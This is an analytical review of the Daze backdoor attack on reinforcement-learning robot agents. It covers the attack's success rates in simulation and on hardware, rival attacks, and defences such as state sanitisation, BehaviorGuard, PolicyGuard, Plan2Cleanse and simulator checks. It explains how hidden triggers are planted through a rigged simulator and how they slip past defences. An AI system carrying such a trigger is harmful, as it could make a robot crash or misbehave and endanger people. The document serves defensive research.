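Rathbun and colleagues varied the spell factor, k, and the poisoning rate together in Hopper. When k is 1, even the action furthest from the target leads to only two random actions, but when k is 16 it leads to 32. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Spell factor k | 0.25% poisoned | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 26.5% | 40.3% | 25.2% |
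| 4 | 79.7% | 89.3% | 69.9% | 55.0% |
| 8 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| 16 | 95.2% | 98.1% | 95.6% | 85.8% |

Longer spells helped at every poisoning rate. The poor results for k = 1 fit the earlier calculation that one or two random actions may reduce the agent's return less than the null transition does. More frequent triggers did not help beyond a certain point. At a rate of 0.25 percent, an agent sees the trigger only about 5,000 times in 2 million steps, and with the longest spells that was enough for a success rate of 95 percent. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that the rate only has to be high enough, and that raising it further makes training less stable.

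The most aggressive combination, k = 16 at 2 percent, lowered the average benign return by a third, to 1,407.7. Rathbun and colleagues say that all the other combinations stayed within one standard deviation of the clean agent, but five were above that range. Higher returns are no problem for the attacker, though they show how noisy the task is.

The same setting also appears twice in the paper with different results. With k = 8 and a rate of 1 percent, Hopper agents averaged 2,321.5 points in the main comparison and 1,926.3 in this one. The success rates, 94.1 and 92.4 percent, are much closer. A 400-point difference between two attacks in Hopper is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them.

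The study varied only these two settings, so it cannot show how much Daze's other parts contribute. An experimenter could test this by removing the mark on dazed states, for instance, or by giving every spell the same length in a task with continuous actions.

### Other training algorithms

Daze worked even better against TD3, with success rates of 99.5 percent in HalfCheetah, 99.9 percent in Hopper and 100 percent in Reacher. Rathbun and colleagues attribute this to TD3's use of next-state values.

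The agents' skill could also explain part of the improvement. A clean HalfCheetah agent earned 14,352 points with TD3, more than eight times as many as with PPO, so random actions could lower its return by far more. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, but it shows that Daze can plant a backdoor in a highly competent agent, whose benign return was 14,660.

The table doesn't show whether Daze harmed the TD3 agent in Hopper, because the clean agent's score is unreliable. Its return is listed as 2,085.4 with a standard deviation of 287.0, exactly the same as PPO's. Two algorithms are unlikely to match to the decimal by chance, so the TD3 entry is probably a copy. If it were correct, poisoning would have raised the agent's return by 58 percent, to 3,292.3.

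Against DQN, raising the poisoning rate from 0.3 to 1 percent increased the attack's success rate in Breakout from 74.1 to 90.1 percent, while in Q\*bert it stayed at about 95 percent. Rathbun and colleagues call these results preliminary. They describe the success rates as above 90 percent in both games, but Breakout exceeded 90 percent only at the higher poisoning rate. At that rate, the poisoned agent's average benign return in Breakout was 8 percent below the clean agent's.

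### The robot tasks in simulation

The intersection and ball-carrying tasks use depth images, so their trigger is an object in view instead of a flag. In the ball-carrying task, a Fetch robot starts three metres from the table. It earns 200 points per metre of progress and 100 for arriving. During training, the simulator slightly varied the plus sign's position, size and depth values so that the robot would also respond to a real foam sign.

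| Task | Measure | Daze | TrojDRL-C | SleeperNets-C | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | success | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | – |
| Intersection | benign return | 226.7 | 223.8 | 158.6 | 238.4 |
| Ball-carrying | success | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | – |
| Ball-carrying | benign return | 392.7 | 375.4 | 404.3 | 441.3 |

Rathbun and colleagues report these scores under the heading "Real World Environments", but all of them come from simulation, so the 92.3 percent figure is not a physical robot's success rate.

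Daze lowered the average return by 5 percent at the intersection and 11 percent in the ball-carrying task. A crash scores 300 points less than a safe crossing, so four extra crashes in 100 runs would account for the whole drop at the intersection. That is a small loss for a simulated benchmark, but someone testing a vehicle might well investigate it.

SleeperNets-C did better here than in MuJoCo. At the intersection it beat Daze's success rate, but Rathbun and colleagues dismiss it because its low benign return would make the attack easy to detect. A single bad run may have caused that low average return. Four agents with about 220 points each and one with −88 would produce the published mean and standard deviation. The fifth agent could have learned to always drive at full speed, which would also explain why the success rate was nearly perfect in every run. A victim would discard that agent,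 train another, and probably end up with a backdoored one that passed the tests.

The ball-carrying result for SleeperNets-C has a standard deviation of 49.4 percentage points, which is too large for five runs. Five success rates that average 74.5 percent can have a standard deviation of at most about 43 points. The reported numbers would fit four runs, with the backdoor working in three and failing in the fourth.

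### What the physical trials measured

For the physical trials, Rathbun and colleagues moved the Daze-trained policies onto a Turtlebot2 and a Fetch robot. They built rooms nearly the same size as the simulated ones, with flat walls around them to keep background objects out of the images. The real depth images were noisier than the simulated ones, but the researchers found that the noise had little effect on the policies.

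The researchers recorded the speeds the robots chose in two runs per task, one with the foam sign and one without. At the intersection, the Turtlebot accelerated and almost never turned when the sign was present. The Fetch robot steered both ways to keep the ball balanced without the sign, but turned almost only to the left with it.

Videos show the Turtlebot with and without the sign in two scenarios, with the other robot either driving straight on or turning right. In the turning scenario without the sign, the Turtlebot waited several seconds and then crossed safely. With the sign present, it began to stop, but drove into the other robot after detecting the sign. This recording is the most persuasive because the robot changes its behaviour partway through a run. In the other task, the Fetch robot immediately spun left into a wall and dropped the ball.

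These trials show that the backdoor can work on real hardware, but not how often, since Rathbun and colleagues report neither the number of trials nor a physical success rate. Two successes in two trials would be weak evidence even if nobody had selected them, because a robot that obeyed the trigger only 22 percent of the time would still produce that result about once in 20 attempts. For ten successes in ten trials to be equally likely, the robot would have to obey the trigger 74 percent of the time. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports such counts for camera-guided robot arms, with up to ten successes in ten trials for both the normal task and the attack.

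Rathbun and colleagues also do not describe any physical trial in which a clean agent encountered the foam plus sign, or a poisoned agent encountered a foam object of another shape. The simulated results make a planted response by far the most likely explanation, but those trials would show how specific that response is to the plus sign.

### Other backdoors on real robots

Rathbun and colleagues present their attack as the first reinforcement-learning backdoor to transfer to real robotic hardware, but backdoors in other robot software came earlier. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), an attack called TrojanRobot put a tampered vision-language model into a robot's perception system and worked in the physical world. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) dates that attack to 2024.

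Even with that restriction, the claim is doubtful. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* appeared in January 2026, a month before the Daze paper, and reports attacks on a physical TurtleBot3. The two groups probably worked in parallel, as Rathbun and colleagues had to submit their paper to the conference months earlier. Daze can still be called the first reward-free attack shown on a real robot, because the other study's method relies on rewards.

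The TurtleBot3 study also took measurements that Rathbun and colleagues did not. Its robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which changed the camera image but not the laser scanner's readings. Depending on the attack, the patch was meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, drive straight ahead or stop. The table shows how often the robot took the intended action, and how often it reached its goal without the patch, for agents trained with PPO and with TRPO, an older, related algorithm.

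| Attack | Success (PPO) | Goal reached (PPO) | Success (TRPO) | Goal reached (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% | – | 93.4% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% | 87.9% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% | 46.5% | 88.2% |
| Patch generator | 83.5% | 89.1% | 76.3% | 90.7% |

The study attributes the rival attacks' failures to their fixed triggers, which a network may learn to recognise only alongside certain scanner readings. After training, the attacker prints just one of the generated patches, so their variety matters only while the network is learning.

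That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it separately. The patch generator is trained to produce patches that provoke the target behaviour. Replacing it with a single fixed patch roughly halved the success rate, perhaps because the fixed patch was less well designed as well as less varied. Other parts of the method mattered nearly as much. The success rate fell to 56.7 percent without random changes to the patch's size and brightness, and to 51.6 percent when the attacker chose the poisoned steps at random. Poisoning 15 percent of steps instead of 5 raised the success rate to 89.4 percent, but the robot then reached its goal only 81.6 percent of the time. Like the Daze paper, the study does not report the number of trials.

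This difficulty did not arise with Daze, because its robots used only a depth camera and the foam sign was visible in the depth data. A robot with a second sensor might respond less reliably. Randomly varying the plus sign during training probably helped it work in the real world, as it did for the floor patch, but Rathbun and colleagues did not test Daze without this variation.

An attack's score in simulation may be a poor guide to how it performs on a physical robot. The continuous version of SleeperNets scored 99.8 percent at Rathbun and colleagues' simulated intersection, while SleeperNets scored 21.3 percent on a real TurtleBot3. The tasks, sensors and implementations all differ, so the gap does not measure what is lost between simulation and reality, but it is still a reason not to treat Daze's 92.3 percent as a forecast for hardware.

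### Replication

No one appears to have published an independent replication of Daze by early December 2026. Later papers cite it but cover other attacks. *When the World Lies* (2026) concerns backdoors in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond, and *UBA-ORL* (2026) concerns agents that learn from stored data.

The simulated experiments should be easy to repeat, since Rathbun and colleagues released their code and settings and each MuJoCo agent trains for only 2 million steps. Training new clean TD3 agents in Hopper would replace the doubtful baseline, and the code should show which of the two published thresholds for obedience the experiments used. The robot trials are harder to repeat because they require the robots and a matching room, but recording the outcomes of even 20 runs with the foam sign and 20 without it would give the first measured success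 rate for Daze on hardware.

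## Detecting and preventing reward-free backdoors

A victim who distrusts a simulator can examine the rewards, the observations, the trained agent or the simulator's code. Rathbun and colleagues write that no existing defence applies directly to Daze. Some defences might still detect the finished backdoor, because an agent that speeds up when it sees a foam sign behaves the same way however it learned to do so. But nobody appears to have tested any of them on Daze, and most need examples of normal behaviour from an environment the victim trusts.

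### Checks on rewards

A victim can flag rewards outside the task's natural range, which exposes TrojDRL and SleeperNets but not Q-Incept. A stricter check recomputes each reward from a separate record of what happened and compares it with the stored reward. Rathbun and colleagues point out that such checks are fairly easy to build, because a reward is a single number, usually with only one correct value. Neither check works against Daze, which leaves every reward correct.

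Low returns are also a poor clue, because most of the random spells occur early in training, when any agent scores badly. They generally become rarer as the agent learns to obey.

### Cleaning the observations

State sanitisation, which Bharti and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to remove the trigger before the agent sees it. The defender collects observations without triggers and finds the directions in which they vary most, using a standard matrix method called singular value decomposition. These directions span a "safe subspace". If they form the columns of a matrix U, the defence replaces each new observation x with

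x̂ = U Uᵀ x

The defence keeps the part of x that lies in the safe subspace and deletes the rest. Suppose an image has two pixels and only the first varies in clean observations. The defence then turns (5, 3) into (5, 0), which erases a trigger in the second pixel but not one in the first.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) tested this weakness with 32,768 sample observations. A safe subspace of 20,000 dimensions neutralised a simple trigger and preserved the agent's performance. It did not neutralise a trigger that resembled normal observations, because that trigger lay inside the subspace.

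A rigged simulator could cause the same failure with any trigger. At the 0.3 percent poisoning rate that Daze used in Atari, about 98 of those 32,768 observations would contain the trigger. The defence might then keep the trigger as a normal part of the game.

A smaller sample would be easier to check by eye. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies sanitisation to programs that control mobile networks, uses 2,048 clean states by default, but eight were enough for full recovery in its tests. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, eight randomly chosen observations would have a 92 percent chance of containing no trigger. But eight observations span at most eight dimensions, far too few to represent the camera images a robot needs.

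BIRD (2023) repairs the agent instead. It reconstructs a likely trigger by searching for input changes that ruin the agent's performance, then fine-tunes the network to stop responding to them. According to the comparison of defences in *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), BIRD needs the network's parameters and clean data. A victim who trained the agent has the parameters, but fine-tuning in the rigged simulator would keep training the backdoor into the agent. Rathbun and colleagues report in their Q-Incept paper that attackers can evade both state sanitisation and BIRD.

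### Three defences from 2026

Newer defences focus on the trained agent's behaviour. *BehaviorGuard* looks for unusual action probabilities, while *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) looks for unusual combinations of observation and action. Chen and colleagues search for triggers before deployment.

| Defence | Needs | Attacks in its main experiments | Daze tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | records of clean runs | TrojDRL, BACKDOORL, MARNet (an attack on cooperating agents), a limited-reward attack, multi-step triggers | no |
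| PolicyGuard | a clean environment and the final reward of each episode | TrojDRL, BACKDOORL, Q-Incept, an attacker who knows the defence | no |
| Plan2Cleanse | a simulator and a reward or other sign of failure | backdoors in two-player games, a mobile network and Atari | no |

### BehaviorGuard: unusual action probabilities

*BehaviorGuard* records how likely the agent is to choose each action in clean runs. Let μ_k and σ_k be the mean and standard deviation of the probability of action k, and p_k its probability now. The drift score is

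½ Σ ((p_k − μ_k) / σ_k)², summed over all actions k

Suppose each of four actions has a mean probability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An ordinary step with probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15 scores 1. If a trigger raises one action's probability to 0.97 and lowers the others to 0.01 each, the step scores about 35.

The defence judges a whole run by combining the average score with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean runs. It intervenes during a run after five flagged steps in a row, replacing the agent's action half the time with the most common action at the same step number in clean runs.

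In Breakout, a TrojDRL trigger cut the agent's average return from 445.3 to 33.1, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 517.8. In Seaquest, the return fell from 1,662.8 to 141.2 and recovered to 1,656.1. The tested attack closest to Daze keeps false rewards within limits, as Q-Incept does. Against it, BehaviorGuard restored all of the lost performance, while BIRD restored 64 percent and SHINE, another defence that reconstructs triggers, restored 72 percent. BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes in total, compared with 6.75 hours for SHINE.

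These results depend on having clean runs for comparison. A victim of Daze could collect them on the real robot, but the robot's action probabilities may differ from those in simulation for reasons other than a backdoor. According to the paper, the defence may need recalibrating when conditions change.

The replacement actions would also work badly for the Turtlebot. The other robot waits for a random time, so the usual action at step 200 might be to drive into the intersection when that robot is still about to cross. The defence also acts only after five flagged steps, so a trigger that appears for only four would never set it off, though a foam sign hanging in front of the camera would probably stay in view for longer.

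The paper also argues that backdoored agents inevitably act a little differently even without the trigger. That may hold for the attacks it tested, but it isn't true in general. The theory behind Daze shows that an agent can follow the best policy exactly in benign states and still obey the trigger.

### PolicyGuard: unfamiliar steps

Guo and Huang use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty is low close to the examples used to fit the model and high far from them. With a single noise-free example and a starting variance of 1, the variance that remains is

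1 − k²

where k is the similarity between the new case and the example, from 0 to 1. A close match with k = 0.9 leaves a variance of 0.19, while a poor one with k = 0.1 leaves 0.99.

The defender records the agent in a clean environment for 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps and fits the model to predict each episode's final reward. The model needs complete episodes as input, but a robot has to detect a suspicious step before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of many recorded episodes, calculates the current step's variance in each, and averages the middle half of the results. A high average suggests a triggered step.

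PolicyGuard gives a randomly chosen triggered step a higher score than a randomly chosen normal step about 86 percent of the time. Against Q-Incept, it did so 84 percent of the time in Pong and 86 percent in Breakout. With a fixed alarm threshold, it caught 75 percent of the triggered steps in Pong and 80 percent in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10 percent of normal steps.

That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in use. If one step in 1,000 contained a trigger, then 10,000 steps would produce about 8 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. A robot that stopped at every alarm would stop about once every ten steps.

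Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about the defence and chose less unusual target actions. In two games, the agent did not learn the backdoor until the poisoning rate exceeded 40 percent, and by then its normal performance had dropped noticeably. This is encouraging, but those attackers used a different method from Daze to plant their backdoor.

The recordings must come from a clean environment. Guo and Huang prove that uncertainty about normal steps approaches zero as the number of recorded episodes grows. If a rigged simulator showed the trigger on 1 percent of steps, 4 million recorded steps would include about 40,000 triggered ones. The same result would then apply to the triggered steps, so the agent's response to the trigger would look normal. Recording 4 million steps on a real robot would take 111 hours at ten steps a second.

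### Plan2Cleanse: a search for triggers

Chen and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves in a simulator and concentrates on the most promising ones. Here a move is part of a possible trigger, such as an opponent's action or the position of a patch on the screen. A sequence is promising if it makes the agent's return fall, so its score is

−(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

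When the possible moves are continuous, the search sometimes tries one at random and otherwise one close to the best found so far. It then replays the best candidates to confirm that they reliably make the agent fail.

Chen and colleagues ran each search from 500 random starting points, with up to 1,000 episodes each. The table shows how often a search found at least one working trigger. PolicyCleanse is an older defence that trains an opponent to look for triggers. Some of the mobile-network backdoors respond more readily than others.

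| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, very responsive | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, moderately responsive | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, barely responsive | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean agents. When a known trigger appears while the agent is running, the defence simulates several alternative actions and picks the one with the highest predicted return. This raised the backdoored humanoid's win rate from 34.7 to 53.3 percent, but each correction took 2,000 simulated steps. In Breakout, it raised the score under the trigger from 16.25 to 20.50, compared with 22.93 when no trigger was present.

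Plan2Cleanse is the most promising of the three against Daze because it needs no clean data. The victim might even be able to run the search in the rigged simulator, as long as the victim's own code adds the candidate trigger after the simulator returns the observation. The simulator would not detect the trigger, so it would execute whatever action the agent chose. In the earlier two-action example, the agent would crash and earn 0 instead of 9. If the simulator added the trigger itself, a null transition would prevent the crash and the agent would still earn 8.1, so the victim would see little sign of danger.

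The victim would still have to guess what kind of trigger to look for. The Atari search only had to find where on the screen a small patch affects the agent, but a search for the foam sign would also have to vary the sign's shape, size and depth across a stack of images. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare triggers.

### Training methods that also affect backdoors

Networks can gradually lose their ability to learn during long training, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Engineers counter it with methods such as clipping large weights or normalising the signals within each layer. *Angel or Demon* examined how seven such methods affect backdoors, alone and in combination, across 14,664 cases.

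The methods had only modest effects when the attacker poisoned training from the start, for example through a rigged simulator. Layer normalisation reduced the attack success rate the most, by 8.8 percent, but it also lowered benign performance by more than 30 percent in two tasks with rare rewards. The effects were larger when the attacker added the backdoor to a finished agent, where weight clipping reduced the success rate by 17.5 percent and benign performance by 20.2 percent.

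Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, made some backdoors more effective. When the attacker added a backdoor to already trained robot-control agents, the method raised the attack's success rate from 17.8 to 32.6 percent. It made almost no difference to backdoors planted from the start, so the study gives victims of a rigged simulator little reason to avoid it.

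The study also measured the sharpness of the loss, or how steeply it rises when the parameters change slightly, and found that poisoning made sharpness fluctuate over a range more than seven times as wide. It proposes monitoring sharpness during training to detect backdoors, but does not include a working detector. One obstacle is that normal sharpness varies greatly between tasks. Another is that all four attacks in the study change rewards. The study links the effect to rare triggers that usually come with large false rewards. Daze has only the rare triggers, so its effect on sharpness might be weaker.

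### Deliberate randomness in honest simulators

Engineers often train robots in simulation with domain randomisation, varying the appearance of the scene, the sensor noise and the physics so that the policy will also work on a real machine. Some training methods also disturb the agent's actions, which teaches it to recover when its motors are imprecise.

Altered images and actions that go wrong are normal even in training that no one has tampered with. Rathbun and colleagues noticed that bright objects made their real depth camera return zeros for whole sections of an image. A simulator that reproduced this fault would show patches at least as strange as a small plus sign. Robot training also often runs hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, far more than a person could watch.

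Noise in an untampered simulator does not normally depend on the agent's actions. In Daze, the disturbance occurs only when a particular mark has appeared and the agent fails to take one particular action. Rathbun and colleagues call for methods that detect such correlations, and expect that keeping false alarms low will be difficult. For example, testing 1,000 image features against 18 actions would require 18,000 comparisons. If each had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an untampered simulator would produce about 180 false alarms.

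A victim could make detection easier by switching off the simulator's built-in randomness and adding noise in their own code. They would then know which images and actions they had disturbed, and any other irregularity would need an explanation. Nobody appears to have tested this against Daze. It would help only if the victim also trained with the built-in randomness off, since a clean result under one setting is weak evidence about another.

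### Checks on the simulator

As an immediate precaution, Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the victim can inspect, either open-source or developed in-house. They warn that code review can miss backdoors, and they did not test whether reviewers would find Daze. Published code protects the victim only if the program they run was built from it. A digital signature can confirm who released a program and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not protect against a malicious author.

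The remaining checks are inferences from how Daze works. Rathbun and colleagues don't propose them, and no one appears to have published tests of them against a rigged simulator.

**Defenders can send known actions and measure the result.** If both of the Turtlebot's wheels turn at full speed, the robot should move forward by a predictable distance. Random commands would be especially revealing because they rarely match the target action, which leads to long random spells. If the spell factor were 8 and the trigger appeared after 1 percent of ordinary steps, each trigger would lead to about 11 random actions on average. The robot's actions would then differ from the commands on about a tenth of all steps, compared with 3.3 percent during the Turtlebot's training.

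Defenders can look for **frozen steps**, the repeated states left by null transitions. These would be suspicious because a moving robot should almost never have exactly the same position and speed twice in a row. This check complements the previous one because a well-trained backdoored agent causes few random spells but many null transitions.

The victim can check for altered steps by replaying recorded ones in a second, trusted simulator. For each step, the victim sets this simulator to the recorded state, sends the recorded action and compares the resulting state with the recorded one. Each comparison should start from a recorded state, because small differences between the two physics engines would otherwise add up. If 3.3 percent of steps were altered, a random sample of 100 would include at least one altered step 97 percent of the time. In Q\*bert, where Daze affected about 0.42 percent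 of steps, a sample of 1,000 would include one 98.5 percent of the time. The trusted simulator could be fast enough for this check even if it is too slow for training. The comparison needs full states rather than camera images, and it would be least reliable during collisions, which different engines may calculate differently.

A victim who could identify mismatched steps could also delete them before the agent trained on them. The agent would then never learn from the punishment for disobeying or the safe outcome of obeying, so nothing would train it to take the target action. Deleting steps would be simple with DQN and TD3 but harder with PPO, which needs unbroken sequences of steps.

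### Training and testing elsewhere

Testing the agent in another simulator or on a real robot is not enough to rule out a backdoor, because the trigger may never appear during the tests. Training a new agent from scratch in a trusted simulator is much safer because it removes the source of the backdoor.

Continuing to train the poisoned agent in a trusted simulator is less certain to work. The trigger never appears there, so nothing directly contradicts what the agent has learned about it. Alternating between the rigged simulator and a trusted one has the same weakness. *BehaviorGuard* includes results for retraining agents poisoned by TrojDRL, and they are mixed:

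| Game | Clean agent | Poisoned agent, trigger present | After retraining, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 752.0 |
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 309.0 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

If the rigged simulator is the only one available, the victim could add marks to the image during training to try to teach the agent that such marks don't change what its actions do. The simulator would not treat these marks as triggers, so the target action would have its true consequences. In the earlier two-action example, the agent stops preferring the target action once about 29 percent of the apparent triggers are the victim's. If the attacker's trigger appeared on 1 percent of steps, the victim would need to show a matching mark on only about 0.4 percent of steps. But the victim doesn't know what the trigger looks like, and showing 100 different shapes that often would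 take about 40 percent of the training steps.
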